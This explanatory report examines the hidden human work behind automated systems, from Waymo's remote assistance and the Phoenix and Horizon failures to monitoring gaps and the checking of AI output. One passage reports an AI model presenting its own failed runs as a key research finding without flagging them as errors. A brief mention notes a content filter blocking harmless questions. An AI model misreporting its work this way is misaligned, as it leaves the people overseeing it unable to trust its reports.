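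The company would not tell the supervisors how many extra people it had hired for surges. The fire and emergency departments asked it to feed their warnings to avoid an area directly into its software, but it would not commit to doing so. A state law gave companies until 1 July 2026 to let first responders reach a human operator within 30 seconds.

Removing a confirmation request also removes a check. During the blackout, police directed traffic by hand at some intersections, and a car that treats every dark signal as an ordinary four-way stop could misread an officer's gestures. Waymo later recalled its cars because of how they responded to such gestures. It is unknown whether the change Waymo made after the blackout made those errors more likely.

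### Where the service stood in late 2026

Waymo's fleet grew quickly. DiMauro (2026), in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*, put it at 4,000 vehicles in October, with a target of 20,000 by the end of 2027. Waymo's figure of 70 agents dates from February, so staffing may have changed since. The company says requests grow more slowly than miles driven because its software keeps improving, but a larger fleet could still leave more cars stranded in the same emergency.

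Cars continued to get stuck in large numbers for reasons other than dark signals. On 4 July 2026 dozens were stranded in traffic after a fireworks display in San Francisco. Some ran out of power and needed towing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). In November Waymo paused its San Francisco service during a storm, when several cars could not get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams, according to Campbell's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026).

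On 5 November three driverless Waymos drove into a construction zone on a California freeway, and the next day another tried to pass police cars that were slowing traffic. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles responded on 11 November by banning the company's driverless cars from freeways until Waymo could show that it had corrected the problem. Waymo suspended its commercial freeway rides nationwide the same day, according to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026).

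Service on ordinary streets continued. Waymo had offered freeway rides in only five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) gives the total as 15 metropolitan areas.

On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls, one over closed freeway lanes and the other over intersections where people direct traffic. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that the recalls covered all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless vehicles. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that the remedy was a software update, so the cars did not have to leave the road.

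The construction zones exposed a limit of remote assistance that adding more agents would not remove. Waymo had already recalled its cars over such zones in the summer. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a filing with the federal road-safety agency, says a car might drive into one at speed because the software gives too much priority to avoiding other hazards or because it fails to recognise the zone. If the software does not recognise a problem, nothing prompts it to request remote help, and people on the road, such as construction workers and police officers, have to react instead.

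A count of requests would miss these cases. The count would even look better if the software became overconfident and failed to request help it needed. A company that reports fewer requests therefore needs to report incidents too.

### Services in which people did most of the work

In three earlier services, people worked, or reportedly worked, on a much larger share of cases. The evidence dates from 2024 and 2025 and describes even older technology, so it is a poor guide to what software can do now.

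The shopping app Nate offered to complete purchases on any retailer's website with one tap. It ran out of money and sold its assets in early 2023. In April 2025 federal prosecutors in New York charged its founder, Albert Saniger, with fraud. They alleged that he had raised more than $40 million by telling investors that the app used AI to buy goods without human intervention, except in unusual cases that the software could not complete. According to the indictment, workers in the Philippines and elsewhere entered the orders by hand, and the share of purchases that the software completed was effectively zero. If these allegations are true, people handled essentially all of the purchases, not just the unusual cases.

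Presto Automation sold a voice system that took orders at drive-through restaurants. In a January 2025 order, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found that Presto had claimed its system removed the need for people to take orders, although the vast majority of orders through Presto's own version needed human help. Before introducing that version, Presto had supplied restaurants with another company's technology without making this clear to investors. Presto, whose shares had already left the Nasdaq exchange, accepted the SEC's order without admitting or denying the findings, and the SEC imposed no fine.

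The Presto case is harder to classify than Nate because the software did some of the work. It might transcribe most of an order correctly and still need a person to fix one item. A restaurant manager could have watched it all day without seeing anyone intervene, since the helpers worked elsewhere. The manager would have seen a real saving in the restaurant's own labour, but part of that labour had moved to people the restaurant did not employ.

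The evidence on Amazon's Just Walk Out shops is more disputed. In April 2024 the technology news site The Information reported that people had reviewed about 700 of every 1,000 sales in 2022, compared with Amazon's internal target of 50. Amazon called this inaccurate. It denied that staff watched shoppers live to produce their receipts, and said reviewers mainly labelled video to improve the software. But it acknowledged that they also checked a small minority of visits in which the system could not reliably identify the purchases.

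Those checks were exception handling, and the two sides dispute how many of the reviews were of this kind. Amazon knew what its reviewers did, but it also had an interest in reporting a low number, and neither side published records that would settle it. The 70% figure should therefore not be used as the share of sales that people rang up by hand. In 2024 Amazon replaced the system in its Fresh supermarkets in the US with trolleys that scan goods as shoppers add them, but it kept selling the system to other businesses. The removal does not prove the report right, since a shop can drop a technology for many reasons.

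### Telling rare exceptions from concealed substitution

The best sign of how far a service depends on people is how much human time goes into each unit of output, compared with the time the job would take by hand. For Waymo's remote agents, it is about two minutes, compared with thirty by hand. At Nate, if the prosecutors are right, a worker had to go through much the same checkout steps as the customer would have. If a company doesn't publish its intervention rate, an outsider can sometimes estimate the human time from the volume of business and the number of people on duty, including contractors, as with Waymo.

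Another clue is whether people's hours grow as fast as the workload. If the invoice company from earlier took on twice as many similar suppliers and its clerks' hours also doubled, the software would be no closer to replacing them. If their hours rose more slowly than the number of invoices, that would suggest the software was taking over more of the work, provided the clerks weren't letting more errors through. One good month isn't enough to show this, because the cases may have been unusually easy.

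An investigator should also find out what has to happen before a case reaches a person. Waymo's software has to send a request. In a service that hides its use of people in place of software, a person may receive every case by default, even if the company calls this a temporary arrangement while the software learns. A simple test is to ask the company to trace several ordinary cases that nobody touched, from a day chosen by the investigator rather than the company. A genuinely automated service should have plenty of them.

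When a company describes human review as training, the timing of the review helps show whether the service depended on it. A review done a week after an accurate bill went out is much more likely to be ordinary labelling than one that must finish before the bill is sent. A long, unexplained delay before each result is a reason to look more closely, though slow software can also cause one.

Secrecy alone is weak evidence of hidden human work. All seven vehicle companies withheld their rates of intervention, and an honest company can have commercial reasons for doing so. Asking what a claim of "no human intervention" covers is more revealing. If it doesn't count remote workers or contractors, the claim could be true even if a person handles every order.

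## Reconciliation: people who make the records agree

A stalled Waymo car blocks a street, so people notice it. Accounting and payroll systems tend to fail less visibly. Two records that should match stop matching, but the software keeps running, and the mismatch goes unnoticed until someone compares them.

### One reconciliation by hand

Suppose that on 31 March the invoice company's ledger shows $248,600 in its bank account, while the bank statement shows $250,930. A clerk has to explain the $2,330 difference. The clerk first ticks off every payment that appears in both records for the same amount, which software can do in seconds, and is left with four items.

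One mismatch comes from late data: the company sent a payment of $4,200 that afternoon, and the bank will not process it until 1 April. Another comes from incompatible definitions. The company recorded a foreign invoice as $9,000, using the exchange rate on the day it arrived, but the bank took $9,150, using the rate on the day of payment. The third comes from a local rule: the warehouse pays a haulier $600 by standing order and tells the accounts office once a quarter. The last comes from a partial failure. The connection to the bank dropped while the software was sending a batch of payments, so the software resent one for $1,120. The bank paid it twice, but the ledger shows it once.

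| | Ledger | Bank |
|---|---|---|
| Balance shown | $248,600 | $250,930 |
| Payment the bank has not yet processed | | −$4,200 |
| Exchange-rate difference | −$150 | |
| Haulier's standing order | −$600 | |
| Duplicate payment | −$1,120 | |
| Corrected balance | $246,730 | $246,730 |

The mismatch caused by the late payment will disappear the next day without any action from the clerk. The clerk enters the exchange-rate difference and the haulier's $600 in the ledger, then rings the supplier to get the $1,120 back.

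Agreement between two records is weak evidence that either is right. The original gap was only $2,330 because the $6,070 of discrepancies behind it partly cancelled out. A clerk in a hurry could have added a single "adjustment" of $2,330 to the ledger. The two records would then have agreed, but the ledger would have overstated the company's cash by $4,200, and nobody would have asked for the duplicate payment back.

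Some of this work comes before any mismatch, when a person copies data between systems that cannot exchange it directly. *The Accelerated Swivel Chair* (Bhasker, 2026) describes six decades of attempts to eliminate this "swivel chair" work, in which an operator turns from one terminal to another. Copying by hand also creates mismatches, through typing errors and values that mean different things in the two systems. Bhasker expects AI to speed this work up rather than end it, because people still have to check much of what AI produces, but the essay offers no measurements.

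### Why exceptions arise

Strong and Miller (1995), in *Exceptions and Exception Handling in Computerized Information Processes*, found that mismatches like these were routine at a large American electronics manufacturer, which paid for the research and asked to remain anonymous. The firm handled about 100,000 orders a year, each with some 250 pieces of information. Its software was supposed to choose a factory for each component, set a shipping date and pass the order to production with little human help.

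In practice the firm employed 100 people, called order processors, to check the orders, and every order needed some manual work. For example, the software scheduled each order only to a month, so someone had to pick the week. Even after this checking, about 8% of orders had a problem that the factory or the customer discovered later.

Some exceptions began with a simple mistake, as when a salesperson specified the wrong component. Others came from the program that assigned components to factories. It worked when the firm installed it, but became outdated as the firm added and merged factories and changed its rules. Order processors learned what sort of mistakes the program made and checked every line of every order for them.

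Strong and Miller's exceptions also include many cases in which nobody made a mistake. The firm's official policy, built into its software, was to fill orders first come, first served. Salespeople still called to ask for priority, and order processors knew from experience which customers were important enough to get it. Management had in effect accepted this, since another policy allowed up to 10% of orders to have priority. Customers also changed their orders within 30 days of delivery, which their contracts forbade. The firm could hardly enforce this rule, because a customer could refuse the goods.

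Writing the official rule into the software made customers' changes harder to process but did not prevent them, and order processors had to resubmit some revised orders as if they were new. Strong and Miller recommend better support for the people who handle such cases. The firm had one good example, a program that worked out how components fitted together. It handled 98% of orders correctly and showed technicians why it could not complete the rest. The sensible remedy for the out-of-date factory program, by contrast, was to update it. The firm was doing so slowly, and Strong and Miller point out that a workaround makes a repair seem less urgent.

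These percentages come from a single firm three decades ago, so they are no guide to current software. But the causes recur in the payroll cases that follow: rules change faster than programs, and people have good reasons to depart from some official policies.

### Queensland Health: a thousand people for each pay run

In March 2010 Queensland Health, an Australian state health department, switched to a new payroll system without a full trial run alongside the old one. KPMG's *Review of the Queensland Health Payroll System* (2012) reported that, two years later, the department needed 1,010 payroll staff, about 500 more than the old system had required, to pay about 85,000 employees each fortnight. For each pay run, the staff carried out more than 200,000 manual processes, or more than two per employee, on an average of 92,000 forms. They also relied on about 130 workarounds.

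Much of the trouble came from late data. The pay run started before the rosters closed, so managers had to estimate how long their staff would work on the last two days. When the estimates were wrong, someone had to correct the pay. About 3,400 people received a total of A$1.7 million too much each fortnight. Employees could also claim for work they had done up to six years earlier.

The pay rules were complicated too. Twelve industrial awards (legally binding sets of pay and conditions) and six agreements together created more than 200 allowances and an estimated 24,000 combinations of pay. Payroll officers had once dealt with particular hospital districts and knew how to read their forms. The department centralised payroll before the new system started, so the officers lost that local knowledge when they most needed it.

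KPMG pressed for a decision on moving the pay date so that the pay run could use the hours people had actually worked. This would remove a cause of the mismatches, whereas hiring more staff would only help correct them faster.

The usual figure for the cost exaggerates the damage. Newman (2013), then the state's premier, was attacking the previous government when he told parliament that a system contracted from IBM for A$6.194 million would have cost about A$1.2 billion by 2017. KPMG's total of A$1,253.5 million covers eight financial years, and A$1,008 million of it is for running and maintaining the payroll, including nine months on the old system. Queensland would have had to pay people to run a payroll anyway. The 500 additional staff are a better indication of what the new system required beyond its price.

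Those staff were at least easy to find and count, because the department employed them for this purpose. According to Newman, repairs had helped to stabilise the system by August 2013, but processing each fortnight's pay still took more than 800 employees.

### Phoenix: cutting the posts first

Canada's federal government cut many of its payroll staff before Phoenix, the software meant to replace them, was running. About 2,000 pay advisers had worked across 101 departments and agencies. They entered promotions, overtime and parental leave into a 40-year-old pay system, completed its many manual steps, answered employees' questions and corrected errors. By early 2016, about 1,200 of these posts in 46 departments and agencies were gone, according to the Auditor General of Canada's *Phoenix Pay Problems* (2017). The government replaced them with 460 advisers and 90 support staff at a new pay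 centre in Miramichi, New Brunswick.

The government expected to save about C$70 million a year, mainly because each adviser would handle more work. The Auditor General of Canada's *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (2018) reports that advisers in the departments had each handled an average of 184 employees' files. The government expected this to rise to 200 after the move to Miramichi, New Brunswick, and to at least 400 with Phoenix. In July 2015, while the old software was still running, the Miramichi advisers could manage only about 150 each. Many were new to the job because many experienced advisers had not moved to Miramichi. The executives in charge kept the target of 400 anyway and went ahead with Phoenix.

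The executives had also cut back the software. IBM had estimated that Phoenix would cost C$274 million to build and introduce, but the approved budget was C$155 million. To stay within it, they removed or postponed more than 100 functions, including the processing of retroactive pay. They cancelled the pilot, and pay advisers never finished the final tests. The department in charge also did not draw on other departments' long experience with complicated pay requests. So the government had taken away most of the people who knew what the work involved without finding out which parts of it Phoenix could do.

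Retroactive pay was a large part of the problem. When an employee stands in for a superior, the request for the higher rate may reach payroll after the work has begun. This is normal and can happen without anyone making a mistake, but Phoenix was designed to receive information in real time. About one in four outstanding pay requests concerned stand-in pay. Departments were also late with simpler information, sending new employees' details an average of eight to ten days after they started.

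Phoenix went live in February and April 2016. Outstanding requests at Miramichi had already more than doubled in the year before the launch, from about 41,800 to 95,600, and they reached 494,500 in June 2017. Part of the rise before the launch happened because more departments were sending their requests to Miramichi, but the Auditor General of Canada also blames centralisation itself. In a sample of employees across the government, 51% had an error in their pay of 19 April 2017. The government had in effect tested working without the advisers, with no way of going back. Because it changed the staff and the software so close together, nobody can say precisely how much harm each change did.

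By mid-2017 the government had hired, planned to hire or reassigned close to 1,400 people to deal with pay problems, more than the 1,200 posts it had cut. The Auditor General of Canada counted about 29% more outstanding requests than the department did, because the department had left out possible duplicates and requests it thought would not affect anyone's pay. But an adviser had to open each of those requests to find out whether it was a duplicate or affected pay.

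A decade after Phoenix was launched, people still handle most changes to pay. *Standing Committee on Public Accounts* (2026), a briefing by Public Services and Procurement Canada, which runs the system, reports that the pay centre processed 104,000 transactions in the month to 25 March 2026, 79,000 of them manually. The proportion was similar over the preceding year, at about 77%. The department puts the accuracy of pay at 98.4% at the end of 2025, but achieving this takes a great deal of manual work.

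On the same date 206,000 transactions were waiting, 92,000 of them more than a year old. The total had been 327,000 in April 2025. The Auditor General of Canada's *Modernizing the Pay System* (2026) gives a backlog of over 233,000 for September 2025, affecting more than 133,000 employees. That figure excludes transactions still within their time limit, but the department's 206,000 includes 74,000 of them, so the difference between the two figures does not measure the department's progress.

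The accounts show how much the extra people cost. The Government of Canada's *Phoenix pay system expenditures, 2024–25* lists C$109.3 million for regular pay operations and C$316.2 million for "extra capacity", which includes the pay centre, satellite offices and client support. Canadian HR Reporter's *Feds extend 800 term contracts* reports the department's estimate of Phoenix's internal cost, about C$4.8 billion. The preliminary cost estimate for its replacement, Dayforce, is more than C$4.2 billion, excluding important costs of moving departments onto it. As of May 2026, the first three organisations were due to switch in 2027–28.

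These costs may become harder to track. In *Don’t hide the cost of Phoenix*, the public-service union PSAC objects that Canada's Treasury Board has recommended ending public reporting of them.

### Horizon: paying to make a faulty account balance

Unlike the payroll staff in Canada and Queensland, UK sub-postmasters, who run local Post Office branches under contract, could not correct the record, yet the Post Office demanded that their accounts balance. They kept those accounts on Horizon, a computer system supplied by Fujitsu. At the end of an accounting period, a sub-postmaster compared the branch's cash and stock with the amounts Horizon showed. If the branch held less, the Post Office treated the difference as a debt.

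Suppose a branch has £10,000 in cash, but a fault has made Horizon record a £2,000 deposit twice and show £12,000. The invoice clerk would look for the duplicate and correct the ledger. The sub-postmaster cannot see what went wrong inside Horizon, so they recount the cash, find £10,000 again, and finally put in £2,000 of their savings. Both figures are now £12,000, but the Post Office has £2,000 that belongs to the sub-postmaster, and the mismatch that might have exposed the fault is gone.

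BBC News reported that the real sums were often in the tens of thousands of pounds, and that some sub-postmasters used their life savings or went bankrupt. Leanne Young, who ran a branch in Bristol from 2006 to 2009, told the BBC that after a false prosecution, she and her parents both lost their homes clearing the debt. According to The Independent's *The Post Office scandal in numbers*, about 1,000 sub-postmasters were wrongfully prosecuted. Many more never went to court. Rayo's *'Wholly unacceptable' behaviour from Post Office and Fujitsu* puts the number of people affected by false shortfalls at around 10,000.

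Sir Wyn Williams, a retired judge, led a public inquiry that published the first volume of its final report in July 2025. It concluded that several senior people at the Post Office knew that the original version of Horizon, used until 2010, could make errors. Some employees also knew of bugs and defects in its successor. Williams found that the Post Office nonetheless "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate" when it prosecuted people (Payne, 2025). The volume records that 59 victims contemplated suicide and that ten of them attempted it.

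That volume covers redress and the harm to sub-postmasters and their families, and makes 19 recommendations. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Post Office Horizon Inquiry Volume 1 Rapid Read* (2025) lists other matters within the inquiry's scope, including what Post Office and Fujitsu executives knew and when. The government was still updating its record of the recommendations in October 2026, on the Cabinet Office's *Post Office (Horizon) Inquiry* (2026) page.

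Counting hours would miss nearly all of this burden, because putting money in a till takes only minutes. As long as the Post Office assumed that Horizon was right, it took every shortfall as carelessness or theft and every payment as an admission, which reinforced the assumption. Queensland's payroll errors led to a demand for more staff because managers accepted that the system was at fault, whereas the Post Office prosecuted some of the people who reported the same kind of mismatch.

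### Signs to look for

An investigator can often find reconciliation work in the accounts. A good place to start is a *suspense account*, which holds amounts that nobody can yet explain. It is better to look at how many items pass through the account and how long they stay there than at its month-end balance. That balance may be close to zero even when the account is busy, because surpluses and shortages offset each other, as they did in the bank example.

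*Manual journals* are entries that someone types directly into the ledger. Many are harmless, such as a regular monthly charge for rent. But if someone corrects the same account in the same direction every month, there is probably an unrepaired fault upstream. The investigator should ask who posts the entry and how that person works out the amount.

Parallel spreadsheets and private lists are another sign. At the electronics manufacturer, an order processor recorded each new order in a personal tracking system. In Canada, the department responsible for Phoenix had to assemble its reports on pay problems from several computer systems, spreadsheets and lists. If staff routinely change the official figure to match the spreadsheet, they are treating the spreadsheet as the real record, and the company should know who maintains it.

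Overtime just before payday or the end of the month can mean people are struggling to make records agree before a deadline. Canadian departments often had to review pay in the evening or at weekends because they got access to Phoenix at short notice. Closing the accounts is a busy time under any system, though, so the investigator needs to find out how much of the overtime is for corrections.

Some checks continue after they are no longer needed. At the firm Strong and Miller studied, staff still gave special attention to orders from one sales region after its management had changed and the problems had stopped. Asking when a check last caught something will identify hours the company can probably save.

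Tidy accounts don't prove that the load is small. A branch whose sub-postmaster had paid in £2,000 of their own money to cover a shortage would have shown no suspense items, unusual journal entries or overtime. If shortages keep disappearing, the investigator should ask whose money is covering them.

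## Weak-signal detection: noticing trouble before the alarm

People sometimes notice trouble while every record still looks acceptable, before there are conflicting records to reconcile or an alarm has sounded. For example, the invoice software accepts both of the bank-detail changes that made the clerk suspicious, because each is valid by itself.

### Why alarms miss some failures

An alarm usually compares a measurement with a limit that somebody chose in advance. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor at Microsoft that reports an incident when more than 4% of a service's calls to other software fail within an hour. Suppose the service makes 1,000 calls an hour, 30 of them for one small customer. If only those 30 fail, that customer gets nothing, but the failure rate is 3% and no alarm sounds. A 2%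 limit would catch the failure but also produce more false alarms.

Sometimes no limit exists because nobody foresaw the problem. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) describes a language model whose answers grew longer, which used up storage and slowed the service. The answers were still valid and no alert covered their length, so the team only discovered the change three weeks later, from a backlog of support tickets. The example is a composite of several companies' experience, so the three weeks are only an illustration.

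Instruments can also mislead the people who use them. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, a control-room indicator led operators to turn off emergency pumps, which contributed to the meltdown, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Command and Control*. Monitoring software may depend on the system it monitors and fail with it. SNAFUcatchers' *Winter storm STELLA*, a report on a 2017 workshop for engineers, describes a faulty update that spread across several hundred machines and stopped the web-server program Apache from starting. Some of the monitoring tools needed Apache too, so the engineers lost them during the repair.

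The same reading can also mean different things at different times. Heavy network traffic is normal at noon and strange at three in the morning. A rule can allow for the time of day, but it's harder to write rules for everything an experienced engineer knows, such as which customer is moving its data that night.

Adding more alarms can make trouble harder to notice, because someone still has to work out which ones matter. *AlertGuardian* (2026) reports that monitoring in large cloud systems produces thousands of alerts a day, which often hide the critical ones, and that an alert typically lacks the context needed to understand it.

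### How people fill the gap

A person who doubts one instrument can check another. An engineer interviewed in Fairewinds' *How Accurate Are The Instruments in Nuclear Reactors?* said that three instruments measuring the same water level at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant sometimes differed by a foot or more. Comparing instruments this way shows that something is wrong but not which reading to believe. An operator who remembers that one instrument usually reads high has a better chance of choosing correctly. A colleague may also know something the instruments don't show, such as that a maintenance crew has just opened a valve.

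In *There is more to monitoring a nuclear power plant*, Mumaw, Roth and colleagues (2000) studied how operators monitor a plant that is running normally. An earlier paper on the fieldwork, *Operator monitoring during normal operations*, reports that the researchers observed and interviewed 27 operators at two plants for more than 200 hours. Both plants were in Canada. One had an older control room with almost entirely analogue instruments, and the other had a newer, slightly more computerised one (Roth, *Finishing the Interface Design*).

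Mumaw and colleagues found that the background was noisy during normal operation, and that the hard part was picking out the changes that mattered and following them up. A common assumption had been that normal operation is placid and that operators mostly wait for something to change. The finding qualifies Bainbridge's warning about people who watch a display on which very little happens, because these operators had plenty to look at and treated monitoring as a problem to solve.

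At both plants, operators adapted the control room to make the job possible. They made important information stand out, reduced meaningless changes, and created information that the designers had not provided. They also used the displays and controls to reduce their own mental work. Suppose a tank takes two hours to fill and its alarm sounds only when it is nearly overflowing. An operator can temporarily set the alarm to sound at three-quarters full, as a reminder, and attend to other things in the meantime. If another alarm keeps sounding because of maintenance work, silencing it makes a new alarm easier to notice.

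Roth calls this "finishing the design". The operators' shifts are declared oversight, since they are employed to monitor the plant. But if the staffing plan assumes the control room is ready to use as built, the time operators spend adapting it is compensation load. The adaptations can also create risks, for example if the next shift doesn't know somebody has moved an alarm setting.

Operators still needed this expertise with more modern equipment. *More About Operator Monitoring under Normal Operations* followed 11 operators for about 88 hours at a plant with more automation and more computer displays. They had to manage their workload to keep it within their limits, and the computerised control room seemed to require more knowledge of the interface. Fieldwork like this is good evidence that operators use such strategies, but it cannot show how many faults they would have missed without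 them.

### Catching incidents in online services

Engineers who keep large websites running do similar work. They notice that something is wrong, find the source, limit the damage and repair the fault. Researchers including David Woods, Richard Cook and John Allspaw call this *SNAFU catching*, after the American military acronym for "situation normal, all fouled up".

The 2017 workshop brought together about 20 people from the online marketplace Etsy, IBM, the stock exchange IEX and Ohio State University. Each company's engineers presented a problem they had handled, and the others questioned them about it. The report claims that without engineers' continuous effort, many online platforms would stop working within days, most within weeks and all within a year. This is an informed judgement, not a test result. The companies also chose their own cases, and their engineers had contained the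 problem in every one, so the cases can't show how often trouble goes unnoticed.

In *Cognitive Work of Hypothesis Exploration During Anomaly Response*, Grayson reconstructed four incidents from the same group's records, mainly from the messages engineers sent each other during them. In one incident, requests to a website were disappearing. The site used a *load balancer*, a program that shares out incoming requests so that no server gets too many.

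The first sign was an email alert that one product engineer had set up. It reported errors connecting to some of the servers. The errors were intermittent, hard for others to reproduce, and too few to trigger the normal alarms. The engineer asked colleagues in operations and infrastructure for help.

They found no errors in the usual logs, which seemed very strange. They worked out that the requests were not reaching the servers, but could not tell where the requests were going. Then one person remembered that the company had recently added a rule that diverted a little of the traffic to some new machines it was trying out. The engineers disconnected the test machines, but the errors continued.

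The people who responded first could see only part of the load balancer's records, so they called in a network engineer with fuller access, who found an old test rule on the same group of servers. The errors stopped after the engineer removed both the old rule and the new one. The new rule had somehow reactivated the old one, which was sending requests to a machine that no longer existed. The load balancer normally checked that a machine could take a request, but test rules skipped this check by default.

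The engineers never fully worked out why the two rules had interacted. They also could not easily estimate the harm to users, because the lost requests were a small share of the traffic and did not show up in the monitoring.

Software sent the first warning, but only because one engineer had decided that the normal alarms were not enough and had set up a personal email alert. Like a clerk's private spreadsheet, such an alert can be essential without appearing in any official description of the system. If the engineer had changed jobs, the emails might have gone to an account that nobody read.

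### Who notices when an AI service fails

Chen and colleagues provide some of the best numbers on how often monitoring misses AI problems. They compared incidents in Microsoft's generative AI services, such as the one that gives customers access to GPT models, with incidents in its other cloud services from June 2020 to February 2024. People, not monitors, reported 38.3% of the generative AI incidents, compared with 13.7% of the others.

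One reason was that the services were new. Almost half were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors were adapted from those for other kinds of software. Another reason was that an AI service can fail without producing an error. Of the severe incidents that Chen and colleagues studied more closely, 14.5% involved invalid output, such as poor answers to simple questions or a content filter that blocked harmless questions. The software had run normally, so users were often the ones who noticed.

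The 38.3% includes reports from both engineers and customers, so it overstates how much Microsoft's own staff caught. Customers can complain about bad answers only after receiving them. Reports from people also took longer to resolve, partly because monitors' reports often linked to a troubleshooting guide.

In *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025) analysed all 156 high-severity incidents on a Microsoft platform for running AI models between April and June 2025. Automated monitoring detected about 74% of them and did not detect the other 26%, or roughly 40 incidents. The reasons they list for late detection include too little traffic to trigger an alert, badly configured alerts and missing measurements. The earlier figure of 38% includes minor incidents and covers many more services, so the fall to 26% is not evidence that monitoring improved.

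Both studies begin with reported incidents. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of faults in services that run language models, separates "loud" failures, such as crashes, from "silent" ones that trigger no alert. It warns that the faults people find and fix are disproportionately loud. A developer discovered one silent fault only by reading through raw output by hand while investigating an error that seemed unrelated. Nobody knows how many similar faults remain undiscovered, so the true share that monitoring misses could be higher than either Microsoft figure.

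### Why this work is the hardest to count

An early catch, like other successful compensation, usually leaves no record, and it can look like a mistake. The SNAFUcatchers report gives the example of a business that stays closed for a time because its engineers can't confirm that a system is working. Since no disaster follows, critics can say the engineers were too cautious and the lost sales were needless.

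Most checks find nothing, but they still take time. A clerk who looks into 30 odd-looking changes of bank details a month, at ten minutes each, spends five hours on them. If one turns out to be fraud and the company records only that case, it will count ten minutes of those five hours.

People may also be unable to explain what they noticed. Woods and Hollnagel describe researchers who watched nuclear operators deal with simulated faults in the year after Three Mile Island. One operator kept going over to check the reactor displays, but the researchers could not see what prompted this. When they asked the operators, they got only vague answers, so a questionnaire about weak signals would have recorded very little.

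A report for reviewers at the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, covers methods that can help with this. An interviewer can take someone through a real incident and ask what made it difficult, or operators can say what they are thinking while they work in a simulator.

People interviewed after an incident already know how it ended. Grayson warns that the resulting *hindsight bias* makes a situation look simpler than it was. In the case of the disappearing requests, the engineers suspected the recent test rule, but disconnecting its machines made no difference. In hindsight, it is easy to overlook this and say they should have suspected the test rules immediately. A reviewer who knows the cause also tends to overlook other changes that looked just as suspicious at the time but turned out to be harmless. Notes and messages written during the incident are better evidence of what people knew than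 interviews are.

### Four usable measures

**Near-miss reports.** A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Near-miss reports are easy to collect and often describe how somebody noticed the problem, but their number depends on where people look and whether they feel safe reporting. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), an advocacy group, discussed 14 near misses at American nuclear plants in 2010 and noted that the regulator audits only about 5% of activities at the plants each year. An increase in reports may mean that a plant has become more dangerous or that its staff are more willing to speak up.

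**Each incident record should show who detected the incident first**, whether a monitor, a member of staff or a customer. The Microsoft figures combine staff and customers, which hides the difference between catching a problem and suffering from it. The measure also gives the first detector too much credit. In another of Grayson's incidents, an automatic alert woke the engineers, but they took about an hour to trace the trouble to a recent change in how the company made backups. And if staff stop looking for trouble, the monitors' share of detections will rise even though the monitors are no better.

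If an engineer posts a message about a problem at 9.20 and the alarm sounds at 10.05, the lead time is 45 minutes. This is probably an underestimate, since people usually notice a problem a while before they write about it. The larger bias is that a successful repair stops the alarm from sounding, so the most useful catches have no lead time to record. An investigator can estimate when the alarm would have sounded by extending the trend to the alarm's limit, but this assumes that the problem would have continued to grow. In Chen and colleagues' closer study, 19.7% of the severe incidents cleared up by themselves.

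False alerts raised by people show some of the effort wasted in trying to catch trouble early. For Microsoft's generative AI services, 6.6% of the incidents that people reported were false alarms, compared with 11.0% of those from monitors. For its other services, the rates were 4.8% for people and 3.8% for monitors, so people are not always more accurate. These rates leave out suspicions that someone checked and dropped without opening an incident, so they understate the time people spend on false leads. Asking staff to note every check for two weeks, including those that found nothing, would capture some of that time, although people will forget the quickest checks. Managers should not set a target for reducing false alerts, because staff would then wait until they were certain before speaking up, and the alarm might already have sounded by then.

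## Checking and correcting the output of AI tools

Users of Microsoft's AI services often had to spot poor answers themselves. People who use *generative AI*, software that produces text, computer code or other material on request, have the same problem at work. For example, the tool produces a report in a minute, and the user then has to check whether it is right.

Someone who writes a report learns which figures came from a solid source and which were guesses, so they know what to recheck. When a tool writes the report, the person checking it lacks that knowledge, and the weak passages read as smoothly as the sound ones. Even a half-finished draft is easier to judge, because its gaps show where the work stopped.

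Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, give an example from the research group Epoch AI. They asked GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, to run a pilot experiment on other AI models. It set the limit on the length of their output too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Someone who read only the write-up could easily have believed it. To find the mistake, a checker had to go back to the runs and ask why so many were empty. The invoice software at least puts an invoice it can't read in a queue, but GPT-6 Astra didn't report the empty runs as errors.

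Checking an AI tool's output belongs to the compensation load if, for example, a company counts the minutes saved in drafting but not the minutes spent reading the draft. If the tool's user doesn't check the work before passing it on, a colleague has to repair it later, and skipping the check makes the user's own figures look better.

### Developers who thought they were faster

The best-known experiment on this subject is *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), a randomised trial by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR recruited 16 software developers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks from those projects and forecast how long each would take. METR then randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task, with equal odds.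 When AI was allowed, most developers used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Because the tasks were fixed before this assignment, splitting the work into more pieces or producing longer code could not make AI look more productive.

Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed the cut had been 20%.

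Checking explains part of the slowdown. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Three-quarters said they read every line of AI-generated code, and all reported having to modify it. From screen recordings, Becker and colleagues estimated that developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output when they could use AI. For a task that takes 100 minutes by hand and 119 with AI, that is about 11 minutes. The developers also spent time writing prompts, waiting for output and sitting idle, but they spent a smaller share of their time coding and looking things up. The extra 19 minutes are the net result of all these changes.

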